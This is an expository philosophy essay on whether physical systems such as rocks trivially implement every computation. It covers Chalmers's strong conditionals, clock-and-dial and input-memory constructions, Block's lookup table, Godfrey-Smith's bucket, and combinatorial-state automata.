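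How a machine would respond to inputs it never receives is a fact about the machine, even if no one can supply those inputs. In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang (2019) imagine a laptop on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants are ants too weak to press its keys. The laptop would still respond correctly if something pressed them.

### Strong conditionals

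An "if" statement about the past can be true by luck. Both times that Putnam's rock left state a between 12:00 and 12:07, it went into state b, so it is true that if the rock left a in that period, it went into b. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional: if the system were in state a, it would go into state b, however it came to be in a. He builds this into the definition of implementation. With the wording adapted slightly, a physical system implements an inputless automaton during a period if there is a function f from its physical states to the automaton's states such that:

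1. for every state of the automaton, there is at least one physical state that f maps to it; and
2. for every line P → Q of the automaton's table, if the system were in a physical state that f maps to P, this would cause it to go into a physical state that f maps to Q.

This definition covers every line of the table, unlike the simple mapping account. An implementation of M therefore needs a physical state for D and must satisfy four strong conditionals, one for each line.

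Chalmers defends requiring D, even though M never reaches it from A and never returns to it. He argues that an automaton often specifies what happens from more than one starting state, and M has a run that starts in D. Most automata of practical interest also have many states that they don't visit on a given run.

Putnam's rock fails this test because its actual transitions are unreliable. A passing cloud could have sent it from a into c, or into a state that has no label.

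The rock also has nothing that corresponds to D. We could pick a state that it never enters, such as being at 300 degrees, and label it D. But M's table sends D to B, so a rock at 300 degrees would have to go into one of the precise states that the actual rock was in between 12:01 and 12:02 or between 12:04 and 12:05. A rock that hot would almost certainly do something else.

Chrisley's complaint that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak leads to a similar requirement. In Putnam's example, Smith's twitch predicted that the glass would break, but it fails the strong conditional because the glass would not break if Smith twitched on another day with no stone in his hand. The animated Turing machine on Chrisley's screen also fails, because if a fault altered one picture, the incoming signal would still determine the next one.

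Chrisley argued that computation involves embeddedness as well as reliable transitions, meaning that a computing system receives inputs from its surroundings and acts on them through its outputs. He thought that requiring both full causation and embeddedness avoids the conclusion that everything realizes every automaton. He added that computational descriptions might still explain something even if that conclusion were true.

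### Putnam's answer about possible worlds

Putnam had anticipated an objection based on counterfactuals and answered it briefly in the main part of his book. The objection was that the rock might have gone into state b even if it had not been in state a, in which case a didn't cause b. This test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, as determined by the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the cause is absent. Putnam replied that similarity between possible worlds is a vaguer notion than realization, which it was supposed to clarify.

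This kind of counterfactual is awkward to evaluate. Suppose the pointer has just moved from stop 1 to stop 2. Whether it would still have moved to stop 2 if it had not been at stop 1 depends on where it would have been instead. It would have moved to stop 2 from the side slot, but to stop 3 from stop 2. To evaluate the counterfactual, we have to decide which alternative is closer to what actually happened, and M's table doesn't include that information.

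Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't raise this question, because they concern only what happens when the system is in state a. The pointer must go from stop 1 to stop 2 in all situations, or perhaps most, regardless of how closely they resemble the actual one. He compares this to the law of gravity, which holds wherever there are bodies with mass. A regularity that holds only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, is not a law.

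The words "or perhaps most" are somewhat vague, but only in the same ordinary way as the claim that a device works reliably. This vagueness does little to support the claim that Putnam's rock implements every computation.

### A clock and a dial

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), many philosophers have presumed that stricter causal and counterfactual constraints like these would get around the triviality arguments. Campbell and Yang also use counterfactuals to define computation. They say a system computes a function if, under some mapping, it would reliably turn each possible input state into the state that corresponds to the function's value. By this definition, the solar system computes its own laws of motion, because the planets would still obey those laws if a giant hand rearranged them. Campbell and Yang accept the weak claim that nearly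 everything computes something, and describe their account as invulnerable to Putnam's and Searle's arguments.

That is fair as a verdict on the arguments that Putnam and Searle gave. But Chalmers himself showed that a small change to Putnam's construction satisfies every strong conditional. The physical system needs two parts:

- A clock is a part that reliably steps through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it.
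- A dial is a part that has as many settings as we need and stays at whichever one it is put in.

Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both a clock and a dial. Different marks on a rock can serve as different dial settings. For a clock, he suggests radioactive decay. We can't predict when the next atom in a piece of granite will decay, but the number of decayed atoms only goes up, for example from 50 to 51. The irregular timing doesn't matter, since a step can take any length of time.

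Let [i, j] be the physical state in which the clock is at position i and the dial is at setting j. Since the dial stays put, [1, 1] leads to [2, 1], then to [3, 1], and so on. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from [1, 2] to [2, 2] and then to [3, 2]. To implement M, we label these states as follows:

| Clock position | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D |
| 2 | B | B |
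| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | A | A |
| 5 | B | B |
| 6 | C | C |

The labels continue in the same way down both columns. On the actual run the dial is at 1, and the system goes through A, B, C, A, B, C. The second column covers D, the state missing from that run. If the system were in [1, 2], labelled D, it would go into [2, 2], labelled B, as M's table specifies. The same holds for every other state in the table, so all four strong conditionals are true even if nobody ever touches the dial.

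The method works for any inputless automaton. We label the first column by starting the automaton in some state and following its table. If any states have not appeared, we start the second column with one of them and follow the table from there. We repeat this with further dial settings until every state has appeared. The physical state that corresponds to A is then a long list of clock and dial positions joined by "or".

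A second automaton differs from M only in sending D to C instead of B. Its first column is the same as M's, and its second is D, C, A, B, C, A. The same clock and dial therefore implement both automata under different mappings. The strong conditional distinguishes the two automata, which Putnam's construction could not do, but it doesn't prevent the rock from implementing both.

This construction also deals with disturbances. Putnam's regions were thin lines of exact states, while [2, 1] includes every state of the rock in which the clock is at position 2 and the dial is at setting 1, whether the rock is warm or cold, wet or dry. In this respect these states are like the stops of the pointer. Chrisley's complaint about causation is also much weaker here, because each position of a good clock causes the next.

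*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that if we can define physical states however we like, including by joining them with "or", we can map even the full counterfactual structure of an automaton onto a physical system. It attributes this observation to Putnam. The clock-and-dial construction proves the claim for automata without inputs.

### Why the clock must not stop or repeat

The last tick of the clock causes a difficulty. Suppose the clock has six positions. The state [6, 1] has the label C, and M's table sends C to A, so the system would have to go from [6, 1] into a state labelled A. But the clock has no seventh position, and the construction doesn't determine what happens next.

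Making the clock start again at position 1 doesn't help. With the dial at 2, the system would go from [6, 2], labelled C, back to [1, 2], labelled D, but M never goes from C to D. Relabelling can't fix this. M never returns to D once it has left it, but a repeating clock returns to every position, so no state of such a system could stand for D.

Chalmers therefore assumes a clock with an infinite sequence of states. He thinks this is fairly realistic, because most continuous systems probably contain one. In classical physics, for example, a cup of tea passes through infinitely many temperatures as it cools towards room temperature. But the clock must also be reliable, and the tea's temperature would soon be changing so little that a draught could reverse the change. The granite's clock is much more reliable, but it stops when the last radioactive atom has decayed. An object with both infinitely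 many states and reliable transitions between them is harder to find than Chalmers suggests.

This doesn't help the functionalist. A clock with a million positions satisfies the conditionals at every tick except the last. Laptops also wear out, and we don't conclude that they never implemented their programs. If a laptop's final failure doesn't count against it, the clock's probably shouldn't either, at least for runs much shorter than the clock's life.

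### How many automata a system can implement

One can also defend the strong conditional by counting. On this argument, any physical system with a fixed causal structure can implement at most a vanishing fraction of the automata it could implement if we could rearrange that structure. The strong conditional would then exclude nearly all of those automata, even if it still allows some unwanted cases.

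A simple version of the count uses a mechanism with n positions, each of which leads to one next position. Each position could have led to any of the n, so there are nⁿ possible tables with n states. Once we have built the mechanism, we can relabel its positions but can't change where they lead. There are n! = 1 × 2 × … × n ways to assign n labels to n positions, so the mechanism implements at most n! of the nⁿ tables.

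The spring-driven pointer, with three stops and a slot, implements 24 of the 256 possible four-state tables. A ten-position mechanism implements at most one in about 2,750 of the ten-state tables, and a twenty-position mechanism implements at most one in about 43 million of the twenty-state tables. If we treat several positions as one, the mechanism also implements some smaller automata, but there are comparatively few of those, and the fraction of tables it implements still shrinks towards zero as the number of positions grows.

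This is compatible with Chalmers's proof that a clock and a dial implement every inputless automaton. The count compares a mechanism with automata that have about as many states as it does, while the clock and dial have many more states than the automaton they are meant to implement. For example, a clock with 1,000 positions and a dial with four settings have 4,000 combined states. They implement only a minute fraction of the automata with 4,000 states, but apart from what happens at the last tick, they implement all 256 automata with four states.

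The count shows that strong conditionals make some computational descriptions informative. If we learn that a twenty-position mechanism implements a certain twenty-state automaton, we have ruled out nearly every other way its positions could have been connected. Even a tiny fraction of the possible automata can be an enormous number, so a strict critic might demand an account that leaves only one computation per system, or close to one. That demand seems excessive, since an ordinary laptop runs several programs at once.

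A more serious difficulty is that computational sufficiency concerns one particular computation, so a small fraction is reassuring only if it doesn't include that computation. If the computation were an inputless automaton, an object with a long enough clock and enough dial settings would run it. Enough settings are easy to get. In a row of marks, each present or absent, every added mark doubles the number of settings. A hundred billion marks would provide as many settings as a machine with a hundred billion on-off switches has states.

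### Too little structure for a mind

Chalmers accepts that his construction preserves Putnam's result in an only slightly weakened form. He concludes that inputless automata are the wrong kind of automaton for describing a mind, not that rocks have minds. He also points out that computer scientists almost never use inputless automata.

From any starting state, an inputless automaton follows a single path until it revisits a state, then repeats the same loop forever. Two paths may join, as the path from D joins the loop of A, B and C in M, but no path forks. A clock provides a path, a dial provides as many separate paths as we need, and combining states with "or" produces the loops and the points where paths join. An inputless automaton has no other structure for a physical system to reproduce.

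Whatever sequence of states a person has gone through, the person would have functioned differently if events in the world had gone slightly differently. Chalmers remarks that a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as his own life without being a cognitive system. Even a fatalist, who thinks that only one sequence was ever going to happen, would leave out something important by describing only that sequence.

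Some opponents of functionalism think the single path is enough for their argument. In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, Bishop (2002) claims only that every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a given program on a given input for a limited time. Bishop still concludes that no functional account could explain feelings and visual experiences. That conclusion depends on whether unused possibilities can matter to experience.

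Chalmers also considers people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. They seem to have no inputs or outputs, but they obviously have minds, so perhaps an inputless automaton could describe a mind. He replies that such people can still respond to inputs. If something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex, their internal states would change in complicated ways. We only have to count the stimulation of these parts, rather than the light that reaches the eyes, as the input.

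When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on the input it receives, so its possible sequences of states branch. A clock alone can't match this branching because it goes through the same states whatever the input, but a system that also records its inputs can.

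## Automata with inputs and outputs

A rock is much less likely to implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it has to respond to something from outside. Putnam accepted this, noting that although he had grouped a system's inner states however he liked, our purposes usually restrict what can count as an input or output. According to Chalmers, Putnam therefore argued only for the weaker claim that a system with the right inputs and outputs, connected in the right way, realizes every automaton with the same input-output behaviour.

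### What can count as an input

The lamp with a push-button shows how inputs and outputs differ from inner states. A functionalist defines the lamp's off state by its role, so any physical condition of the lamp that plays this role counts as the off state. The input and output are specified more narrowly, as a press of the button and light from the lamp. If a passing cloud could count as a press and a falling leaf as light, we would have to say that any garden contains a working lamp.

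Shagrir explains that Putnam's proof extends fairly naturally to inputs and outputs if we define them only by their place in the automaton's table, because we can then treat them much like inner states. If inputs and outputs must involve particular physical organs, a rock doesn't implement the automaton because it has no eyes or muscles. But this is an awkward way for a believer in computational sufficiency to exclude the rock, because the difference between a rock and a thinking organism should lie in how complex their organization is, not in which organs they have.

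A rule between these two extremes is hard to state. Anyone who thinks minds can be made of different materials will probably want to count a hydraulic machine as equivalent to an electrical one, with water pressures in place of voltages. Pruss (2019) compares how complicated it is to specify a valid input for each system in microphysical terms. The specification may be much more complicated for the hydraulic machine than for the electrical one, while that of a quite different system, which we don't want to count, may be closer in complexity to the electrical machine's. If we accept the hydraulic machine despite its complicated inputs, it is hard to justify rejecting the other system.

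### From functionalism to behaviourism

Suppose a box receives a 0 or a 1 every second and always outputs 0. We want it to realize a parity automaton, which has two states that record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A 1 switches the state, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and the automaton outputs 0 at every step.

If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the automaton goes from even to odd, stays there, and returns to even. The box never repeats a maximal state, so we can label its successive states even, odd, odd and even. Under this labelling, the box receives the right inputs, goes through the right states and produces the right outputs. Putnam would conclude that it realizes the parity automaton. The same method works for any other automaton that always outputs 0, and for any system whose behaviour matches an automaton's.

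Behaviourism is the view that having a mind consists only in being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists reject it because they think the processes between stimulus and response matter too. But if Putnam is right, every system with the right behaviour also has the right inner organization, so the functionalist's extra requirement excludes none of these systems. Putnam concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

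Shagrir adds that the rock and the human would then have the same inner computational organization and differ only in the inputs and outputs they can handle.

### Inputs that the box did not receive

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels fit only the inputs that the box actually received. If the first input had been 0, the parity automaton would have stayed at even, but the construction does not ensure that the box would have gone into a state labelled even. The strong conditionals require that it would have, because they cover every combination of state and input in the automaton's table.

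Adding a clock and a dial doesn't help with automata that take inputs, though it is enough for those that don't. The input doesn't affect the clock, so the clock's second position would have to represent the odd state after a 1 and the even state after a 0, and a mapping can assign it only one state. Relabelling can't fix a mapping when two combinations of state and input lead to the same physical state but should lead to different automaton states.

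Chalmers then repairs the construction himself. The system needs an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A device that makes a separate mark for each input would do. We label each memory state with the state that the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. We use further dial settings to cover any states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state. Chalmers proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares.

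### A box that counts nothing

Suppose the box still always outputs 0 but now records each input. The record is blank before the first input, and we label it even. After three inputs there are eight possible records. We label 000, 011, 101 and 110 even, and 001, 010, 100 and 111 odd. The table shows what happens at the third input.

| Record after two inputs | Label | If the next input is 0 | If the next input is 1 |
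|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | even | 000, even | 001, odd |
| 01 | odd | 010, odd | 011, even |
| 10 | odd | 100, odd | 101, even |
| 11 | even | 110, even | 111, odd |

All eight transitions match the parity automaton, and so do the six possible transitions at the first two inputs. The output is always 0, as it should be. The box would have gone into a correctly labelled state even if the inputs had been different, so the strong conditionals are true until the box runs out of room for new marks. It doesn't need a dial, because the automaton can reach both of its states from even. The box receives inputs from its surroundings, and each record reliably causes the next, so it seems to meet the requirements of causation and embeddedness that Chrisley thought would defeat Putnam's argument.

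Yet no part of the box responds to whether the number of 1s is even. To label a record such as 1101 correctly, we have to count the 1s ourselves. An ordinary parity device could be a switch that flips at each 1. The switch would be in the same position after 110 as after 000, and we could read the answer from it without knowing the inputs.

The box's record fits other automata equally well. A two-state automaton that takes 0s and 1s as input has four combinations of state and input. Each combination can lead to either state, so there are sixteen possible transition tables. With a dial, the box implements all sixteen, provided the automaton always outputs 0.

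The box implements the automaton under Chalmers's definition, which requires only that a suitable mapping exists, whether or not anyone has worked it out. To exclude the box on the grounds that the counting happens in the mapping, we would need a further rule about which mappings to allow or how the system's parts must work.

### The prime-tester

In Chalmers's example, an automaton receives a number, exhaustively calculates whether it is prime, and outputs 0 at every step, including the last, whether or not the number is prime. It has the same input-output behaviour as a trivial automaton that outputs 0 whatever it receives. A device that implements the trivial automaton, and also has an input memory and a dial, therefore implements the prime-tester.

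The prime-tester takes many steps to test a number and receives no new number during them. The memory has to record these blank steps too, so that the device is in a different state at each one. We then label the record "7, blank, blank" with whatever state the prime-tester reaches two steps after receiving 7. Whoever works out the labels has to do all the arithmetic, since the device does none.

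Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks we probably have to accept it. One could avoid it by requiring that a system's inner states affect what it does. This condition would exclude the device, because its record doesn't affect its output. But it might also exclude a genuine prime-tester, whose calculation doesn't affect its output either. Chalmers leaves open whether a better condition of this kind exists.

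This is almost as bad for functionalism as the result Putnam claimed. If finite-state automata are the right way to describe minds, two people who behave alike must be mentally alike, as long as each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. Few functionalists would want a person's mental life to depend on carrying a camera. But the result no longer implies that every rock has a mind, since most objects don't behave like people.

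### Merging states that behave alike

Chalmers gives another argument that functionalism reduces to behaviourism, which Putnam didn't mention and which doesn't need input memories. It uses a standard theorem about minimizing automata. Two states are equivalent if every series of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging all the equivalent states gives the simplest automaton with the same behaviour. Any two automata with the same input-output behaviour reduce to the same simplest automaton, and both implement it.

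In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith discusses a machine that sells cokes for 15c and accepts only 5c and 10c coins. It has three states, which we can call empty, 5c and 10c. It can reach the 10c state by receiving one 10c coin or two 5c coins. Another designer might give the machine separate states for these two cases. Those states would lead to the same outputs whatever coins came next, so minimization merges them, restoring the three-state machine.

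Chalmers draws a conclusion about minds by adding a premise about irrelevant detail. Suppose a cognitive system implements both a complicated automaton and a simpler one, the complicated one implements the simpler one, and each is enough to produce the system's behaviour. On this premise, the system has its cognitive properties because it implements the simpler automaton, and the rest of the structure is a detail of how it does so. If so, any two systems with the same behaviour have the same cognitive properties, because both implement the same simplest automaton.

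The premise is plausible for the coke machine, which seems to work in essentially the same way whether or not it distinguishes a 10c coin from two 5c coins. It is much less plausible for the prime-tester, whose states all lead to an output of 0 for ever. Minimization merges those states into one and so removes the calculation. By the premise, someone who silently works out whether each number is prime and always says "zero" would also be mentally the same as someone who says "zero" without thinking. A functionalist has good reason to deny this. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid behaviourism must reject either the premise or finite-state automata as the basis for cognition.

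### The giant lookup table

The result about input memories also applies to a machine that Block invented in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute behaviourism about intelligence. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a simple machine searches the list for conversations that start with it, picks one, and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that start with all three sentences, and so on.

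In another version, the machine follows a tree in which each possible remark leads to a different branch, where the programmers have stored one sensible reply. If a person could choose from only 100 remarks at each of 20 turns, the tree would have 10⁴⁰ complete paths.

Block thinks that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence of intelligence. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He also argues that the method could cover all human behaviour, because an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many stimuli, like a camera that records black and white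 dots.

The machine's position in the tree is an input memory, since each series of remarks leads to a different place. We can label each place with the state an intelligent automaton would have reached after the same remarks. If the automaton gives the same replies, the tree implements it, at least until the hour is up. The tree also avoids the objection that the record makes no difference to the output, because the machine's position determines its next reply.

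Chalmers is less certain that a finite tree implements the automaton, because the conditionals fail at the ends of its branches. But he points out that humans have finite lives too, and he thinks it would be troubling even if only an infinite lookup table had to be as conscious as a person. A functionalist who agrees with Block about the toaster therefore needs a stricter account of implementation or a different kind of automaton.

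McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disagrees with Block and argues that the table need not come from programmers who think of every reply. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table by working out its replies in advance, as a programmer might optimize any program for speed. McDermott thinks we should grant the optimized program whatever mental states we grant the original. He suggests that we go wrong by concentrating on the simple program that searches the table and ignoring the table itself.

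McDermott shows that human ingenuity needn't have gone into each reply, which weakens Block's remark about the pun. His comparison with ordinary optimization is less convincing. Programmers count an optimized program as equivalent to the original because it gives the same results, but behaviourists and functionalists disagree about whether that is enough for having the same mental states. If the original program had thoughts, it may have had them while the procedure was working out the table, and the finished table might only store the results.

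### Godfrey-Smith's bucket

Putnam's weaker result applies only to systems that already behave in the right way. In a 2009 paper, *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism*, Godfrey-Smith argued that we can give almost any complex system the right behaviour by changing its transducer layer. This is the boundary through which a system interacts with its surroundings, such as the retina in a human being. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, quotes the main steps, which turn a bucket of water into a coke machine:

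1. We drop 5c and 10c coins into the bucket. The coins of each kind must be physically very similar, and we must drop them in a uniform way.
2. Each coin sends the water into a new state that it has never been in before. The ripples also affect the air at the surface, and this effect is different each time.
3. We work out in advance how the air would move after every possible series of coins, and sort these effects into those that call for no response, a coke, or a coke and change.
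4. We build a device that detects the movements of the air and responds accordingly.

The table shows the first two coins.

| Coins so far | Device's response to the last coin | Label for the water's state |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | empty |
| 5c | nothing | 5c |
| 10c | nothing | 10c |
| 5c, 5c | nothing | 10c |
| 5c, 10c | a coke | empty |
| 10c, 5c | a coke | empty |
| 10c, 10c | a coke and 5c | empty |

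The water is an input memory, because each series of coins leaves it in a different state. With the device attached, the bucket behaves like the coke machine and would also have responded correctly to other coins. We can map the water's states to the machine's three states by joining them with "or". Godfrey-Smith claims that we could turn any sufficiently complex system into a behavioural duplicate of an intelligent agent in the same way. The bucket would then differ from a brain mainly in its boundary layer. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith sums up the paper's target as the claim that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

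However, the boundary device must recognize 14 different movements of the air for three coins, and more than two million for twenty. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that its designer would need enormous knowledge of the water. To make the bucket converse like Aunt Bertha, the designer would have to build something like Block's whole tree into the device. A functionalist could reasonably say that such a device is part of the system whose organization matters, not just its boundary, and that the bucket is then another lookup table. But the line between boundary and interior isn't sharp, since the retina also processes the signals it passes on.

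The water is also an unreliable memory. Schiller notes that tiny differences in how a coin falls would change the ripples, and the device might then fail to recognize them. The bucket is therefore a poor implementation if transitions must be reliable, but a more stable memory would avoid the problem.

### Swapping states and looking inside

Schiller replies that two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system works or adjusting its transducer layer. In an ordinary computer, we can replace a logic gate with another that is physically similar, and the computer still runs. Schiller argues that the bucket fails this test. The state after a 10c coin and the state after two 5c coins share a label, but if we swapped them, the next coin would produce different ripples, and we would need a new device to interpret them.

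The bucket probably does not fail the test. If the water were in exactly the state that follows a 10c coin, another 5c coin would produce ripples for which the device is already set up to release a coke. Schiller considers a similar objection, that swapping states with the same behaviour preserves that behaviour, and replies that the physical outputs would change, forcing us to redo the mapping. But the original mapping already covers those outputs, except near the end of the run. The recording box passes the test even more easily. If we replaced the record 00 with 11, a further 0 would still lead to a state labelled even, a further 1 to a state labelled odd, and the output would still be 0.

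Godfrey-Smith also thinks that functionalists need to restrict which physical states they group together, but notes that functionalists often welcome a weak requirement because it lets very different materials realize the same organization. *Reduction in Real Life* describes two ways to read the coke machine's table. On one reading, the table only summarizes the machine's behaviour, so nothing inside the machine could show it to be wrong. On the other, it implies that one 10c coin and two 5c coins lead to the same physical state, so we could open the machine and find that the table is false. The second reading would exclude the bucket, as long as "one or other of these two states of the water" doesn't count as a single physical state.

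Godfrey-Smith favours a stricter approach, based on David Lewis's view that a functional description specifies roles that ordinary parts of the system, or their states, must occupy. To test such a description of a car engine or a brain, we would "pop the hood" and look for the occupants. There is little to look for in a finite-state automaton, because it is in one undivided state at a time and its table lists no parts. Chalmers draws a similar lesson from the prime-tester and replaces the single state with a list of components that affect one another.

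## Automata whose states have separate parts

Unlike finite-state automata, most computers have states made up of parts. A Turing machine has a head and a tape with many squares, and a brain has billions of neurons that affect one another. Chalmers therefore proposes describing minds with a formalism called the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of components, [S1, S2, …, Sn], each with a finite number of possible values. A separate rule for each component determines its next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. Often the rule depends on only a few neighbouring components.

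A counter with two wheels and a button is a small example of an automaton whose state has separate parts. Each wheel shows 0 or 1. Pressing the button flips the right wheel, and flips the left wheel only if the right one was showing 1. Successive presses take the counter from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. Without a press, nothing changes.

We could also describe the counter as a finite-state automaton with four states, one for each combination of digits. Chalmers grants that finite combinatorial-state automata are no more powerful than finite-state automata. The difference lies in what they require of a physical system. With the wording adapted slightly, a system implements a combinatorial-state automaton if:

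1. each component corresponds to a separate physical region of the system, and a mapping takes the states of that region to the values of the component; and
2. for every combination of component values and inputs, if the regions were in states that map to those values and the system received those inputs, this would cause the regions to go into states that map to the correct next values, and the system to produce the correct output.

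The two wheels meet this condition. If someone turned the left wheel by hand, the next press would still give the right result for the new combination.

### Why a record of the inputs is no longer enough

A box with an input memory that records every press implements the four-state version of the counter. To implement the two-component version, the box needs a region for each wheel. Suppose each region keeps its own record of the presses, and we label the records as follows:

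| Presses on record | Label in the left region | Label in the right region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The labels then repeat every four presses. As long as both regions have recorded the same presses, the labels match the counter, no matter when or how often someone presses the button.

The definition also covers combinations in which the records differ. Suppose the left region has one press on record and the right region has two, so both are labelled 0. After another press they have two and three, and both are labelled 1, but the counter should go from 00 to 01. Relabelling can't fix this, because the left region's next record depends only on its own last record and the button, while the left wheel's next digit also depends on the right wheel. The left region's new record would need the label 0 if the right wheel had been at 0, and 1 if it had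 been at 1.

A critic could object that this test is too strict, since the two records would never differ unless someone tampered with the box. The parts of a brain also change with age, and nobody expects half of a child's brain to work properly with half of an adult's. If we required correct transitions only for combinations that can arise normally, the two records would pass. Schiller holds that Godfrey-Smith's argument about the bucket of water extends to combinatorial-state automata, and whether it does seems to depend on which combinations the test covers. A more moderate test could require correct transitions for parts taken from nearby moments. This would exclude the records, which fail when they are only one press apart, without requiring a child's brain to work with an adult's.

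### A record that copies everything

Chalmers found a construction that passes even the strict test. It requires each region to register the states of all the regions as well as the inputs. Suppose three regions contain the strings of marks a, b and c, and the system receives input I. Each region then replaces its string with one that joins all three old strings and the input, so [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. The regions now contain the same string, but we can label it differently in each.

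The two-wheel counter needs only two strings. Suppose the left region contains a string labelled 0 and the right region one labelled 1. After a press, both regions contain a new string, made of the two old strings followed by a mark for the press. We can tell from it that the counter was at 01 and should now be at 10, so we label the new string 1 in the left region and 0 in the right. Mixed combinations also work, because each leads to a new string that records which combination it was.

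The drawback of this construction is that the strings grow very quickly. With three components, they become about three times as long at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. If each mark took up one atom, a string that began as a single mark would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, roughly 10⁸⁰, by step 168. An automaton complex enough to describe a mind would have far more than three components. With a billion, the string would need more atoms than that by the ninth step. Chalmers estimates that this would happen within a fraction of a second of a brain's activity.

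He argues that any construction of this kind must grow in the same way. Suppose n components each have k possible physical states. Together they have kⁿ combinations, and at the next step each component needs a different state for each combination. At the step after that, each component needs k to the power n² states. A system that can distinguish kᵐ possibilities has a size proportional to m, so each component's size increases by a factor of n at every step. In the two-wheel counter, if we ignore the inputs, each region would need 2 states, then 4, 16 and 256.

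A real wheel needs only two states throughout, because its mechanism keeps the current digit and discards the rest of the history. The copying system can't safely discard anything unless it has a mechanism that sorts the combinations according to the counter's table. A system with such a mechanism would itself be performing the counter's computation.

Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system could implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton by copying, and probably no physically possible one could. This is a strong reply to the claim that a rock has a mind, but it is less effective for small automata and short runs. With two components, the strings grow only about a millionfold in twenty steps, so an ordinary laptop could store them. The laptop would then implement the two-wheel counter for twenty steps by copying, if we ignore what happens at the end of the run, as we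 did for the clock and the lookup table.

The larger systems trouble Chalmers even if they are only logically possible. One option is to accept that they implement the computations, just as Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible book. Whether they would also have minds depends on how computation and mind are connected. If the connection is a law of nature, it doesn't settle whether systems that the laws of nature rule out would have minds. If it is logically necessary, the enormous copying system would have a mind. Chalmers would rather exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

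### Why the parts need separate regions

All of this depends on the requirement that each component has its own region. Without it, the box with a single record of presses would implement the two-wheel counter. We could say that the left wheel is at 0 whenever the record contains 0, 1, 4, 5 and so on presses, and that the right wheel is at 0 whenever the number of presses is even. Both "wheels" would then be ways of grouping the states of one undivided record. Chalmers shows that the same method works for every combinatorial-state automaton, so implementing one would require no more than implementing the corresponding finite-state automaton.

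Sprevak makes the same point with prime numbers. We can replace the list [S1, S2] with the single number 2^S1 × 3^S2. The counter's states 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 1, 3, 2 and 6, and a press takes 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 back to 1. Each number has only one prime factorization, so we can always recover the list from it. Any extra difficulty in implementing the automaton therefore has to come from the physical requirement that goes with the list, rather than from writing its states as lists.

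But the requirement excludes some real computers. In a machine with virtual memory, the system stores data wherever there is free space and tracks it with a pointer, so a component may move from place to place. Sprevak adds two cases in which components share a place. A system could store different components as electromagnetic waves of different frequencies in the same space, like the signals of AM radio stations. It could also use a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory in which pulses travel through the same mercury and differ only in their timing.

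Chalmers suggests two ways to deal with virtual memory. One is to use a weaker notion of independence that doesn't require fixed regions. The other is to say that the machine implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers, and that this automaton has a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one we are interested in. This keeps the physical test strict, but the mathematical relation also needs limits, because if any relation were allowed, we could bring back the contrived groupings there.

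### Whether rocks can pass the test

Sprevak considers the independence of components the most important element of Chalmers's account, but he argues that separate regions are not enough to block the triviality arguments. His construction has four steps:

1. Choose as many regions of a rock as the automaton has components, so that each region borders the others.
2. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's method it goes through the states of any automaton we like.
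3. Treat whatever happens at the borders as the regions' inputs and outputs, and label these events however we like.
4. Choose the labels so that each region's next state follows from the states of all the regions, as the automaton's rules require.

The rock as a whole then goes through the right lists of values. Sprevak says it isn't hard to make the transitions hold in other circumstances too, but he doesn't give the construction.

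This last step looks like the hardest. Suppose we put a clock and a dial in each region. The left region's clock would advance whatever the right region was doing, so it would fail on mixed combinations, just as the separate records did. To avoid this, the left region would have to respond to differences in the right region that reach it across the border. If it merely registered all of them, and the right region did the same, the records would grow as they do in Chalmers's construction. If it responded only to the differences that matter to the automaton, the rock would contain a mechanism of the right kind. Sprevak's argument therefore shows that a rock can match a trace of a combinatorial-state automaton, but not that it can satisfy the strong conditionals.

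His criticism that the region requirement is too strict is more successful. Chalmers needs a notion of independence loose enough to allow pointers and radio frequencies but strict enough to exclude arbitrary groupings, and it must not depend on what anyone treats as a part. Sprevak thinks the idea is right but has not yet been worked out. He would explain independence by what the physical features represent, and acknowledges that this raises its own problems.

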